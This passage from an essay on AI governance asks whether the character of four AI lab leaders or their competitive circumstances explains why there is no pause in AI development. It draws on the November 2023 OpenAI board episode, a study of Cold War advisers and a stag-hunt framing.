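| Other firms | They can catch up during a pause | Selling access to models that others can copy |
| Investors | They can withhold money or replace a chief executive | Raising money on the promise of fast progress |
| Law | Rivals can't safely agree on a common pace | Little, if they press for legislation |
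| China | Only governments can make the deal | Describing AI as a contest that one side must win |
| Verification | Nobody can rule out hidden models | Limiting what evaluators may see |
| Ambition and mistrust | Some mistrust comes from past conflicts | Most of it |

A pause of several years would need China's participation and much better verification, so the obstacles to it are mostly outside the four leaders' control. The leaders are more responsible for the lack of a short pause, because most outsiders could not overtake them in a few months and each leader could stop some of the work without signing anything. It would still be unfair to blame the whole failure on their characters, because each would risk stopping while the other three continued.

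One reply to Grace was that a pause would require the people in charge to be afraid. Events since April partly support this. After the attack on Hugging Face, all four men publicly backed a slower pace but set no common limit.

### A different leader, or a different rule

One way to tell whether character or circumstances explain a particular case is to ask whether a different leader would have acted differently in the same position. OpenAI came close to testing this in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman for not being candid with it. Emmett Shear, whom the board soon appointed interim chief executive, had said publicly that AI development should slow down a great deal. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. We don't know what Shear would have done with more time, but the episode suggests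 that a cautious leader needs the consent of staff and investors, which favors circumstances as the explanation.

The effects of institutions and people are hard to separate because institutions choose the people. Boards and investors choose chief executives, and they are unlikely to choose someone who wants to stop racing. Ten successive leaders might all race because the selection process keeps picking the same sort of person. An observer would conclude that character made no difference, even though the company had never had a leader with a different character.

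Advisers can be replaced as well as leaders. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, studied 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers during the Cold War. They found that aggressive decisions became more likely as hawks came to dominate the discussion, even after they accounted for the president's own views.

One can also ask whether the same leader would act differently under another rule. If Altman or Musk would accept a waiting period that the law imposed on every developer, but not one that applied only to his own company, then competition explains his present conduct better than ambition does. If he would lobby against the law or look for ways around it, ambition is the more likely explanation.

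| Would a different leader hold back? | Would the same leader hold back under another rule? | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Strong incentives to race |
| Yes | No | The leader's own character or view of the danger |
| Yes | Yes | Rules loose enough for character to matter |
| No | No | Mutual mistrust, or changes too small to matter |

The last row also requires asking whether the leader would hold back under the present rules if he were sure his rivals would too. If he would, the situation is a stag hunt, and a new chief executive at one company will race just as the old one did because the others are still racing. A small fine won't change that. Until its rivals slow down, nobody can test Anthropic's conditional promise to pause.
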